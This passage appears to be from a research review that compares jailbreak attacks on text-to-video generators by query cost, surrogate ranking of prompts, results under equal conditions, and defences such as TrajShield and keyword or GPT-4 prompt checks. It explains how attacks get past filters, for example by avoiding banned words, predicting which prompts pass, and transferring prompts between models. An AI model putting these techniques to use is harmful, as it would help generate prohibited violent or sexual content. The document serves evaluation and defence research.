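To isolate the effect of continuity, researchers would have to change the timeline while keeping the words the same. They could submit SceneSplit's scenes in a random order, or swap the beginning and end in BSB and TFM. A word list would treat both versions the same, and a moderation model could confirm that they look equally harmful. If the success rate didn't change, the order of the descriptions would matter little, and the attacks would work mainly because of what the prompts mention and omit. Researchers could run this test without unsafe material by using an open model and a ban they add themselves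 on something harmless, such as red balloons.

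## How many generations does an attack need, and can cheaper models replace them?

BSB averaged 2.46 video queries per request on Veo 3.1, while T2V-OptJail's settings allow 120 scored prompts. The two numbers are hard to compare because some researchers count every submission, others count only the videos they generate, and Liu and colleagues report no query count for T2V-OptJail.

### Five averages from one experiment

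The average query count in TempQ-Jail depends heavily on the counting rule. Fang and colleagues count blocked submissions as queries and record 11 queries for a request if all ten allowed attempts fail. This gives an average of 6.3 queries per request, but their published figures also yield several other averages for the same experiment.

| What the average counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Submissions, successful requests only | 3.8 |
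| Generated videos, all requests | 5.2 |
| Submissions, all requests | 6.0 |
| Submissions, with each failure counted as 11 | 6.3 |
| Submissions per successful request, including those spent on failures | 9.1 |

About 34.6% of requests failed, so counting each failure as the ten queries it actually used lowers the average from 6.31 to 5.96 queries per request. The filter blocked 12.7% of queries, leaving an average of 5.2 videos per request.

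*SceneJail* (2026), which describes an attack on multimodal language models rather than video generators, uses the first convention. The attack's two versions averaged 2.51 and 2.09 queries over successful requests, with a limit of 25. This convention can make a poor attack look efficient. For example, an attack that succeeded on 1% of requests, always on the first try, would average one query.

Fang and colleagues also report AUC-TP, the average strict success rate over all budgets from one query to ten. A request that first succeeds on query q counts as a success for 11 − q of those ten budgets, so

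average queries = 11 − 10 × AUC-TP

TempQ-Jail's AUC-TP of 0.469 therefore gives 6.31 automatically. Its leads on the two measures are a single result.

### The video attacks on one scale

The next table lists the published average number of queries for each method and the maximum it could use. The last column divides the average by the success rate to include queries spent on failed requests.

| Method and target | Maximum | Average | Success rate | Queries per success |
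|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts, Veo 3.1 | 1 | 1 | 39.2% | 2.6 |
| BSB, Veo 3.1 | 9 | 2.46 | 69.6% | 3.5 |
| SceneSplit, Veo 2 | 15 | 5.54 | 78.2% | 7.1 |
| TempQ-Jail, CogVideoX-5B | 10 | 6.0 | 65.4% (strict) | 9.1 |
| SPARK, four hosted systems | 9 | 5.1 to 6.2 | 34% to 48% | 11 to 18 |
| T2V-OptJail, four systems | 120 | Not reported | 37.9% to 67.1% | Up to 179 to 317 |

BSB's low average needs an explanation. Its search has at most three stages, with up to three videos in each. If every failed request had used all nine videos and every successful one only one, the average over all requests would still be 0.696 × 1 + 0.304 × 9 = 3.4. Peng and colleagues may have averaged over successful requests only, which would put BSB's true number of queries per success above 3.5. Some failed searches may also have stopped early, because the search ends when its own check reports a success,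 and GPT-5 may then reject the video.

Many of SPARK's failed searches clearly stopped early. With the easiest stopping threshold, searches averaged only 2.5 to 3.1 queries and succeeded on 14% to 20% of requests.

The meaning of a SPARK query is less clear. Ying and colleagues write that a text check removes about 70% of candidates before any video is generated. With at most nine candidates, that would leave fewer than three videos per request, rather than the reported five or six queries. With the strictest threshold, the average was 8.1 to 8.8 queries out of a possible nine, which leaves almost no room for discarded candidates. Either the check removed far fewer than 70%, or the reported queries include candidates that never reached the video model. In the second case, the default search would have generated only about two videos per request.

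They also call SPARK highly cost-effective because it succeeds about 60% of the time, compared with 34% for direct prompts, while using about six queries instead of one. But by those figures, SPARK needs about ten queries per success and direct prompts need about three. The comparison also combines the 60% from the main test with the query count from the smaller one.

Direct prompts need fewer queries to get some unsafe video from a list of requests. But an attacker who wants a particular video can't replace it with an easier one. The additional queries in an optimized attack produce successes on requests that fail when submitted directly, and the average understates how useful those successes are to that attacker.

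### Later attempts achieve less

SceneSplit's attempt count is the easiest to check because Lee and colleagues report success rates on Veo 2 after one, five, ten and fifteen attempts. If failed requests used all 15 attempts, those rates imply an average between 5.3 and 6.6. The reported average of 5.54 is in that range, so it most likely includes the failed requests.

The rates also show how quickly the returns from further attempts fall. The last column gives a range because the successes could have come early or late within each group of attempts.

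| Attempts | New successes out of 220 | Attempts per new success |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94 | 2.3 |
| 2 to 5 | 40 | 10 to 13 |
| 6 to 10 | 28 | 11 to 15 |
| 11 to 15 | 10 | 25 to 29 |

On Hailuo, the last five rounds of attempts added only two successes, about one for every 90 attempts. An attacker who accepts a slightly lower success rate could therefore save many generations, and a provider that limits repeated attempts would mostly prevent late successes.

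SceneSplit's average number of attempts also depends on the other requests in the test. The attack saves a summary of each successful approach in a library and reuses these summaries on similar requests. Without the library, the average rose from 5.54 to 6.22 attempts and the success rate fell from 78.2% to 69.1%. The library starts empty, so it wouldn't help an attacker with a single request, for whom 6.22 is the better estimate.

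One of the paper's smaller tests seems to use a different counting rule. With a limit of five attempts, SceneSplit succeeded on 60.9% of requests and averaged 2.50 attempts. Counting each failure as five attempts would give an average of at least 2.56, even if every success came on the first attempt.

### From queries to money and time

Hosted services often charge for each generation, as Peng and colleagues note. When the price depends on length, the cost of a request is

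cost = number of clips × seconds per clip × price per second

Suppose, for illustration, that clips last five seconds and cost 10 cents per second, or 50 cents each. At the reported averages, BSB would cost $1.23 per request, SceneSplit $2.77, and SPARK between $2.55 and $3.10. T2V-OptJail would cost up to $60. For 700 requests, BSB would cost about $860 and T2V-OptJail up to $42,000. A different price would change these amounts but not their ratios. If the provider doesn't charge for blocked prompts, methods that submit many of them would cost less.

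SceneSplit took 323 seconds per request on Veo 2, or about 58 seconds per attempt, including the time the language models took to run. Running all 220 requests one after another would take almost 20 hours. Each success took nearly seven minutes, counting the time spent on failures.

At the same pace, 120 attempts would take nearly two hours, and T2V-OptJail's full test of 700 requests would take 57 days on one system. Running many requests in parallel would shorten this, if the provider's rate limits allowed it. The query counts also don't reflect the risk of account suspension, which could matter more to an attacker than the price of the clips.

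Few researchers apply the longest prompt searches designed for image models to video unchanged, because videos take so long to generate. At SceneSplit's pace, SneakyPrompt's average of 24.5 queries on DALL·E 2 would take about 24 minutes, and DiffZOO's maximum of 1,968 queries would take about 32 hours.

The amount of computation per query also differs between papers. Fang and colleagues generated 17-frame clips at 480 × 480 pixels with 20 denoising steps. At the same frame rate, the five-second clips in the SPARK tests would have 40 frames. Six queries in Fang and colleagues' test therefore probably took much less computation than six in the SPARK tests.

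Finally, some methods replace video generation with other work. BSB can run up to 90 text simulations per request, each with one language-model call for the guess and another for the harm rating, so a long search needs about 180 calls, plus the rewriting. These calls cost far less than 90 videos, but a count of 2.46 video queries doesn't include them.

### What a surrogate replaces

A surrogate model is a cheaper model that predicts how the target would respond. It can replace the filter, the video generator or the judge, and each replacement saves something different.

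| Replaced part | SPARK | BSB | TempQ-Jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | GPT-4o's rating of the prompt | Llama Guard 3, run locally | Predicted chance of passing |
| Video generator | Nothing | A language model's guess about the event | Predictions made from the prompt |
| Judge | Harm rating of a caption | Harm rating of the guess or of a caption | Predicted risk and persistence |

If a surrogate replaces only the filter, the attacker avoids submitting prompts that the target would have blocked, but still needs a video to evaluate each remaining candidate. If blocked prompts are free, the surrogate saves little money, although it still helps when submissions are limited.

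Replacing the judge doesn't reduce the number of videos an attack has to generate. SPARK, for example, needs each video before it can caption and rate it. Ying and colleagues list this dependence on generated videos as a limitation and suggest that lightweight surrogates could reduce the cost.

The large savings come from replacing the video generator, whose output is also the hardest to predict. The surrogate has to estimate from the text what a video model would generate, including its mistakes. Liu and colleagues suggest a free local proxy for T2V-OptJail but leave it to future work. An open video model could serve as the proxy, which would remove the provider's charges but still require GPU time for every clip.

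The language models that write and score prompts are easier to replace with cheaper ones. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini in SPARK lowered success rates only slightly, from 34% to 48% down to 32% to 46%. With the small model Qwen-7B, success rates fell to between 20% and 30%. The same model proposed and rated the prompts, so it's unclear from this test which task Qwen-7B did badly.

SceneSplit shows a similar pattern. It scored 76.4% when Qwen-30B wrote its prompts and 78.2% when GPT-4o did, a difference of four requests out of 220. A cheaper language model therefore reduces the cost of each attempt without much loss, but the attack still needs about as many videos.

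### How TempQ-Jail ranks 40 candidates

TempQ-Jail replaces the filter, generator and judge with small neural networks that work only from text. It makes all its predictions before the first submission and doesn't learn from the target during the attack.

For each original request, the program prepares 40 candidate prompts. Ten are general rewrites, ten follow DACA's approach, ten follow T2V-OptJail's, and ten combine several approaches. A text encoder turns each candidate into a vector of 384 numbers. Five networks, trained separately on 450 earlier examples, then predict three things from the vector:

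- p: the chance that the prompt passes the filter.
- risk: how likely the video is to show the unsafe content.
- time: how likely that content is to persist.

The program also measures how similar the candidate's meaning is to that of the original request (sim). It combines the scores into a predicted utility:

U = p × (0.30 × sim + 0.25 × risk + 0.25 × time) + 0.10 × u

Here u measures how much the five networks disagree about risk and persistence. It gives a small bonus to candidates whose results are hard to predict.

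Suppose the provider bans red balloons, and the networks agree about three candidate prompts. A is vague, B is indirect but specific, and C is nearly as plain as the original request.

| Candidate | p | sim | risk | time | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.402 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.150 |

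B ranks first. C is the most likely to show a balloon if it reaches the generator, but it will probably be blocked. A would probably pass but produce something else.

Before ranking the candidates, the program adds random noise to each utility, so that tiny differences between predictions don't determine the order. Fang and colleagues describe the effect of this noise as limited, but its published scale of 0.1 is large compared with the utilities. The chance that a candidate overtakes one whose utility is higher by d is

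1 / (1 + e^(d / 0.1))

A is 0.087 below B, so it would still go first about 30% of the time if they were the only two candidates. If there were 40 candidates, one with a utility of 0.5 and the other 39 with 0.3, the best candidate would be submitted first only 16% of the time. The disagreement bonus has little influence on the order because it can add at most about 0.025 if all scores lie between 0 and 1.

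The program then submits candidates in their final order. Because of the ten-query limit, at least 30 of the 40 never reach the target.

### What the ranking achieved

TempQ-Jail reached strict success on 48.9% of requests within five queries and 65.4% within ten. Without the persistence condition, the rates were 63.7% and 79.7%.

None of these percentages is possible in a single run on 70 requests. For example, 34 successes would be 48.6% and 35 would be 50.0%. All four match an average over five runs, with 171 strict successes out of 350 at five queries and 229 at ten. Repeating the test would make sense because the added noise changes the order each time. Averaging the runs would make a lucky order matter less, but the results would still come from the same 70 requests.

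Fang and colleagues also removed each main part of the method.

| Version | Strict success, 5 queries | Strict success, 10 queries | Average queries, failures as 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.9% | 65.4% | 6.3 |
| Without the mixed candidate pool | 45.2% | 61.1% | 6.6 |
| Without value estimation | 42.0% | 57.8% | 7.0 |
| Without ranking | 44.6% | 60.5% | 6.8 |

The value estimates made the largest difference, but each gap is only about three to five requests out of 70. Three of the six success rates for the reduced versions (45.2%, 57.8% and 60.5%) don't fit an average over five runs, so the researchers may have tested these versions differently.

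It is also unclear what the version without ranking did. If the predictions didn't affect the order, they couldn't have helped, and that version should have performed like the one without value estimation. The two differed by about two requests, which could be chance, or the version without ranking may still have used the predictions in a simpler way.

The networks may have learned mainly to recognize the weakest source of candidates, the general rewrites. These made up 25% of the pool but only 8% of the first five candidates. The share of DACA-style prompts rose to 34%, that of T2V-OptJail-style prompts to 32%, and that of combinations to only 26%. Leaving out the general rewrites and choosing at random from the rest would give similar shares, about 33% each. To find out whether the networks can also identify the better prompts within a source, researchers could compare TempQ-Jail with a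 random order of the 30 other candidates.

### Do the savings cover the training?

The networks learned from 450 examples of candidates and their results, taken from requests outside the test set. The paper calls them "candidate-query examples", so each probably required a submission to the target. Spread over the 70 test requests, they would add 6.4 queries per request, slightly more than the reported average of 6.3.

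In an average run, the full method used about 417 submissions and had about 46 strict successes, or 9.1 submissions per success. Counting the training examples raises the total to 867 submissions, or about 19 per success. The version without value estimation needed about 11 per success, so on this test the surrogate used more queries than it saved.

An attacker with more requests could spread the training over all of them. If the success rates and query counts stayed the same, the full method would match the version without value estimation after about 300 requests and do better after that. A change to the provider's filter or video model could require retraining before then.

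Other methods have similar overhead that their query limits leave out. RPG-RT's limit of 15 tries per request doesn't include its training, which Lee and colleagues did on only one system because of the computation required. If each of RunawayEvil's 5,000 training pictures required just one video, training would add 25 videos for each of its 200 test pictures.

Training in advance can still be worthwhile if the training system is cheaper than the target. An attacker could train on an open model and save the limited queries for a hosted one. But Fang and colleagues trained and tested TempQ-Jail on the same system, so their results don't show whether its predictions would remain useful on another.

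### When predictions mislead

A search that picks the highest prediction tends to pick an overestimate, as with a judge's scores. If 40 candidates all have a true utility of 0.3 and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest prediction will be about 0.52 on average. Adding more such candidates would raise the highest prediction further without improving the attack.

TempQ-Jail's results for gore may show a failure of this kind. It succeeded on 27% of gore requests within five queries, compared with 41% for T2V-OptJail, even though a quarter of TempQ-Jail's pool follows T2V-OptJail's approach. If the pool contained equally good prompts for gore, the networks ranked too many of them below the first five. The test had few gore requests, so chance could also explain part of the gap.

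Predictions from text also miss some of what the generator does, so BSB checks its guesses on a few real videos. Without those checks, it used an average of 5.28 video queries instead of 2.46. Peng and colleagues report that running more than 30 text simulations per stage brought little further success. Searching longer for prompts that satisfy a guess doesn't help if the guess is wrong.

If a stand-in filter is stricter than the real one, the attacker discards prompts that would have worked, and if it is more lenient, the attacker wastes submissions on prompts that the real filter blocks. BSB uses Llama Guard 3 as the stand-in for all four commercial systems, although their filters probably differ. BSB's success on all four suggests that an approximate filter is good enough for its search, but the paper doesn't report how often Llama Guard 3 agreed with the real filters.

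TempQ-Jail had an easier prediction problem than an attacker would face on most hosted systems. The target model always used the same starting noise, so the same prompt always produced the same video. If the training examples used that noise too, the networks may have learned which prompts work with it. On a service that changes the noise for each generation, the networks would have to predict how often a prompt works.

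Fang and colleagues don't report how accurate each of the three predictions was. They could check this on their existing data by comparing the predicted chance of passing with the share of prompts that passed, and doing the same for risk and persistence. Repeating the check with a different filter or different starting noise would show which prediction fails first, without attacking a commercial service.

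## Do the published results hold under equal conditions, stronger filters and newer models?

Most papers on video jailbreaks compare a new attack with a few older ones and choose their own requests and judge. Fang and colleagues tested six published attacks and their own TempQ-Jail on one model with one filter, using the same 70 requests and up to ten queries per request. The two oldest attacks, DACA and T2V-OptJail, beat the four newer published ones by a wide margin.

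### Seven attacks on one system

The target was CogVideoX-5B behind the GPT-4o mini filter. Strict success requires the unsafe content to persist, and basic success does not.

| Attack | Strict, 5 queries | Basic, 10 queries | Strict, 10 queries | Strict successes out of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempQ-Jail | 48.9% | 79.7% | 65.4% | 46 on average |
| DACA | 43.4% | 72.9% | 61.4% | 43 |
| T2V-OptJail | 44.3% | 77.1% | 57.1% | 40 |
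| BSB | 26.6% | 47.1% | 38.6% | 27 |
| SceneSplit | 12.9% | 35.7% | 24.3% | 17 |
| SPARK | 17.7% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 15 |
| TFM | 13.1% | 27.1% | 20.0% | 14 |

This contradicts several earlier rankings. Peng and colleagues found that BSB succeeded more than three times as often as DACA on all four of their targets, and that SceneSplit also beat DACA easily. Ying and colleagues found that SPARK beat DACA on CogVideoX-5B itself, 50% to 35%.

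DACA leads BSB by 16 requests, which is unlikely to be chance. SceneSplit, SPARK and TFM are within three requests of one another, so their order may be due to chance. TempQ-Jail beat T2V-OptJail by 4.6 points after five queries and DACA by 4.0 points after ten, which is only about three requests each time. With a single query, T2V-OptJail was slightly ahead of TempQ-Jail.

The persistence condition doesn't explain the reversal, because DACA and T2V-OptJail have an even larger lead in basic success.

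### Why the order changed

The clips had only 17 frames, or about two seconds. SceneSplit describes several scenes, while BSB and TFM need the model to show a change from one state to another. If a request has three stages and the clip ends during the first, the unsafe part never appears. DACA describes a single scene, which can fit into a very short clip.

SPARK's result suggests that clip length isn't the whole explanation. SPARK also sets a single scene, so a short clip should hurt it less, yet it did about as badly as SceneSplit and TFM. In the five categories the two papers share, Ying and colleagues measured success rates of 73% for SPARK and 50% for DACA on the same model, using five-second clips and no filter. The filter that Fang and colleagues added can't explain SPARK's lower success rate either, because 88.5% of SPARK's queries passed it and then produced a safe video.

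The test may also have prevented the newer attacks from using feedback. Fang and colleagues write that they first fixed each method's sequence of prompts. For the six older attacks, all twelve ten-query results correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 70. Seven of the twelve five-query results do not, but all seven match an average over five runs. We would expect this pattern if each attack had ten fixed prompts per request and the researchers changed the order of the prompts between runs. Reordering would change which prompts were among the first five, but all ten would have been used after ten queries.

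If that is what happened, SceneSplit, SPARK and BSB couldn't use feedback from a failed attempt to revise the prompt. On Veo 2, SceneSplit succeeded on 60.9% of requests within five attempts with feedback and 46.4% without it. But T2V-OptJail also relies on feedback, and it still came close to DACA.

The filter could help explain why, because it blocked only direct and explicit descriptions. A light rewording may have been enough to pass it. Attacks that disguise a request more heavily would then lose some of its meaning without passing more often. A stricter filter might reverse the order again. However, the filter doesn't explain why SPARK beat DACA in the earlier test, which used no filter.

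The choice of requests may also have favoured some attacks. The test left out requests for which at least one attack produced fewer than ten usable prompts, so frequent failures to produce a usable prompt did not count against an attack.

TempQ-Jail may also have implemented some attacks better than others. Prompts in the style of DACA and T2V-OptJail make up half of its own pool, so the team had a reason to get those two attacks working well. Jiayang Liu co-authored the T2V-OptJail, BSB and TempQ-Jail papers, which could have helped with implementing T2V-OptJail and BSB. But DACA, which shares no author with TempQ-Jail, did about as well as T2V-OptJail and much better than BSB.

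The comparison is good evidence that the newer attacks' advantage depends on the test conditions, but weaker evidence that DACA is the better attack on a hosted system, where clips are longer, filters differ and attackers can respond to failures.

### One attack, several scores

SPARK's scores on the same four hosted systems differ between two papers. Ying and colleagues reported averages of 52% on Pixverse, 60% on Hailuo, 58% on Kling and 52% on Seedance. The TFM paper, by Chen and colleagues, lists SPARK under its earlier name, VEIL, and gives lower scores of 45%, 48%, 46% and 44%, respectively.

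Chen and colleagues probably reprinted existing results instead of running the tests again, perhaps taking SPARK's lower numbers from a different draft. Of SPARK's 56 category results (14 categories on four systems), 39 are lower in the TFM paper, 17 are identical and none is higher. If the researchers had run the attack again, at least a few should have been higher by chance. For direct prompts, Ring-A-Bell and DACA, 165 of the 168 category results are the same in both papers. The papers also share three authors.

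TFM is the stronger attack only against these lower numbers. Compared with the averages in the SPARK paper, it ties on Pixverse and Hailuo and trails by 9 points on Kling and 7 on Seedance.

SceneSplit has had more independent testing. It shares no authors with the papers by Peng and colleagues or Fang and colleagues, or with *TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a defence and tests it against several attacks. *TrajShield* does, however, share authors with SPARK and TFM.

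| Attack and target | Attack's own paper | Later paper | Source of the later result | Shared authors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK, Pixverse V5 | 52% | 45% | Chen and colleagues | Yes |
| SPARK, Hailuo 02 | 60% | 48% | Chen and colleagues | Yes |
| SPARK, Kling 2.1 Master | 58% | 46% | Chen and colleagues | Yes |
| SPARK, Seedance 1.0 Pro | 52% | 44% | Chen and colleagues | Yes |
| SPARK, CogVideoX-5B | 50% | 25.7% (basic) | Fang and colleagues | No |
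| SceneSplit, Kling v1 | 78.6% | 56.0% | Peng and colleagues | No |
| SceneSplit, Sora 2 | 68.6% | 52.3% | Peng and colleagues | No |
| SceneSplit, Sora 2 | 68.6% | 93.3% | Zou and colleagues | No |

SceneSplit's success rate on Sora 2 thus ranges from 52.3% to 93.3%. The highest rate is the least impressive, because direct prompts already succeeded 90.7% of the time in that test and SceneSplit added less than three points. In the test by Peng and colleagues, it added nearly 20 points to the benchmark prompts' 32.7% on Sora 2, and between 15 and 21 points on each of the four systems.

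An attack's gain over unaltered prompts in the same test is therefore more informative than its success rate. The tests on hosted systems found gains for SceneSplit, which supports Lee and colleagues' claim that it helps, but these were much smaller than the 38 to 45 points they reported. The seven-attack comparison didn't include unaltered prompts, so gains can't be calculated from it.

### What a stronger prompt check blocks

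Ying and colleagues tested SPARK against two additional checks. The first was a strict list of banned words that screened prompts before they reached Hailuo. They tested it with 45 prompts about pornography, violence and illegal activities.

| Attack | Hailuo's own filters | With the word list added |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts | 48.9% | 6.7% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 40.0% | 15.5% |
| DACA | 37.8% | 15.6% |
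| SPARK | 86.7% | 80.0% |

SPARK lost only three successes, because its prompts rarely contain the banned words.

The second check, in which GPT-4 screened each prompt for harmful intent before the video system received it, was harder to evade. In the same three categories on Hailuo, SPARK's success rate averaged 29% with this check, compared with 80% under the word list. The next table gives the results for all 14 categories, with 15 prompts in each. Its second column comes from the other tests that Ying and colleagues ran on a set of this size.

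| System | SPARK, no added check | SPARK, GPT-4 check | DACA, GPT-4 check | Ring-A-Bell, GPT-4 check | Direct prompts, GPT-4 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixverse | 38% | 14% | 4% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Hailuo | 48% | 27% | 10% | 5.5% | 3% |
| Kling | 34% | 20% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Seedance | 34% | 30% | 6% | 4% | 1.7% |

With the GPT-4 check, SPARK kept between 37% of its successes (on Pixverse) and 88% (on Seedance). SPARK did much worse on the smaller set even without the check, so comparing its success rates under the check with its main results of 52% to 60% would overstate GPT-4's effectiveness. Its results on small sets are also inconsistent. For pornography on Hailuo with default settings, its reported success rate is 53% in one test of 15 prompts and 93% in the word-list test.

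The GPT-4 check may have been unusually easy for SPARK to pass. SPARK's search discards prompts that GPT-4o rates as malicious, so the remaining prompts had already passed a check by one OpenAI model before another evaluated them. DACA and Ring-A-Bell don't screen their prompts this way. A check built on another company's model might match GPT-4o's ratings less often and block more of SPARK's prompts.

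Ying and colleagues also report no results for harmless prompts with either check. A filter that blocked everything would reduce every attack's success rate to zero, so we can't tell from this test whether a provider could use such a strict check without blocking too many harmless prompts.

TrajShield is a defence that rewrites prompts instead of blocking them. A language model predicts how the described scene will develop and, if the prediction includes something unsafe, changes that part of the description. Zou and colleagues tested it against DACA, Ring-A-Bell, SceneSplit, SPARK and direct prompts on six hosted systems. With TrajShield, every attack success rate was between about 6% and 21%. The success rate of SPARK, one of the two strongest attacks without the defence, fell to 12.9% on Seedance and 18.1% on Kling.

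They also compared TrajShield with simpler defences, using direct prompts only.

| Defence | Pixverse 5.5 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 70.0% | 70.3% | 90.7% |
| Banned words | 62.3% | 58.7% | 82.4% |
| Toxicity classifier | 45.9% | 34.6% | 68.3% |
| Ordinary rewriting by a language model | 31.3% | 42.2% | 51.6% |
| TrajShield | 15.6% | 16.0% | 20.9% |

Human reviewers reached nearly the same results as the automated judge, with 16.2%, 15.7% and 19.4% for TrajShield, so the improvement is unlikely to come from the judge alone.

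The comparison leaves out T2VShield, an earlier defence that combines prompt rewriting with checks on the video, even though Zou and colleagues call it the only comprehensive defence for video generators. Their results therefore don't show whether TrajShield works better than T2VShield. Like the GPT-4 check, TrajShield faced attacks that were not designed against it. The main text doesn't describe any test in which SceneSplit or SPARK used feedback from the defended system, as a determined attacker would.

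TrajShield had little effect on 300 harmless prompts about everyday activities. The average similarity between prompt and video changed from 0.719 to 0.717 on Pixverse and from 0.717 to 0.701 on Veo. Everyday scenes are an easy test, though. A harder test would use harmless prompts for scenes where banned content would be plausible. If a provider banned red balloons, for example, the defence might predict one at an ordinary birthday party and rewrite a scene that would never have contained one.

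### Prompts moved from one video model to another

An attack could also become less effective when someone reuses its finished prompts on another video model. The main evidence comes from TEAR, an attack by He and colleagues. Its transferred prompts succeeded 76.4% of the time on average, while prompts made for the model being tested succeeded more than 80% of the time on four of the five models.

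TEAR's prompts lose little effectiveness when transferred to other models, which suggests that training mostly didn't produce prompts that work only on the model that generated the training videos. It could easily have done so, because it rewards videos from that model that match the unsafe request and stay consistent over time, along with text that a classifier labels harmless.

An automated search can select a prompt because the judge wrongly flagged its video. The transfer results are also some evidence that such errors did not produce a large share of TEAR's successes. A random false alarm on a Wan video will not usually happen again with a new video from Veo, so if many successes had been false alarms, the rate should have fallen further on other models. Mistakes that the judge makes consistently, such as treating every dark scene as violent, could still carry over.

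If the team transferred every finished prompt, the 76.4% success rate means an attacker can expect about three in four to work on the second model. If they transferred only the prompts that had already worked on the first model, the 76.4% leaves out the prompts that failed there. With a success rate of 80% on the first model, the overall rate on the second would then be 0.80 × 0.764, or about 61%, only slightly better than the roughly 57% that the best older method in the paper reached without transfer.

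The requests also covered only six categories (violence, gore, self-harm, pornography, illegal activity and disturbing content), with 65 requests in each. Prompts may transfer less well for requests involving public figures or copyright, where the model has to draw a particular face or logo.

RPG-RT was less consistent. Most of the advantage it gained from training on Veo 2 disappeared on Sora 2, although that experiment reused a trained prompt writer rather than finished prompts.

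### Newer versions

Reusing a jailbreak prompt after a model update is like transferring it to a closely related system. The new version might have better filters, but it might also follow prompts more closely and generate unsafe scenes that the old one couldn't.

At first sight, newer systems look much less safe in Zou and colleagues' results. The table compares their results for direct prompts with earlier results for direct or benchmark prompts.

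| System | Earlier source | Version | Success | Version tested by Zou and colleagues | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixverse | Ying and colleagues | V5 | 28% | 5.5 | 70.0% |
| Hailuo | Ying and colleagues | 02 | 33% | 2.3 | 68.9% |
| Kling | Ying and colleagues | 2.1 Master | 35% | 2.1 | 51.4% |
| Seedance | Peng and colleagues | Apparently 1.5 Pro | 36.1% | 1.5 Pro | 69.9% |
| Veo | Peng and colleagues | 3.1 | 39.2% | 3.1 | 70.3% |
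| Sora | Peng and colleagues | 2 | 32.7% | 2 | 90.7% |

Only Pixverse and Hailuo clearly changed version, and their rates rose by 42 and 36 points. But the rates for the other four also rose, by 16 to 58 points, though their version names stayed the same or nearly the same. Whatever raised those four rates could also have raised the first two, so the table doesn't show that the updates made the systems less safe.

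The difference is most extreme for pornography on Sora 2, where direct prompts succeeded 96% of the time. Peng and colleagues found 4% and Lee and colleagues found 0%. The 96% is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that Sora 2's output checks blocked more than 95% of unsafe videos in every category it measured. (The text of *TrajShield* attributes the 90.7% average to Kling, but the category results show that it belongs to Sora.)

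Three human annotators arrived at 91.6% for Sora by majority vote, so a lenient automated judge probably isn't the cause. The annotators may have used a broader definition of unsafe than the other teams did. Zou and colleagues may also have accessed Sora through a service with weaker filters, or OpenAI may have changed the filters between the tests.

The choice of prompts also matters. The same team tested the six systems with 50 prompts from SafeWatch, a collection of real unsafe material. No system exceeded 48% with these prompts, while all were at least 51% with the benchmark prompts.

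These differences could easily hide the effect of an update, as the results for Kling show. Peng and colleagues measured a 35.3% success rate for the benchmark prompts on Kling v1, and Ying and colleagues measured 35% for direct prompts on Kling 2.1 Master. The two tests of Kling 2.1 differ by 16 points, so a real change of ten points in either direction between versions could easily go unnoticed despite the similar rates.

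Two teams that test the same version of a model by name may still be testing different systems. Chen and colleagues warn that providers may change their models and filters without notice, which may also change success rates. A result for "Kling 2.1" may therefore not apply a month later.
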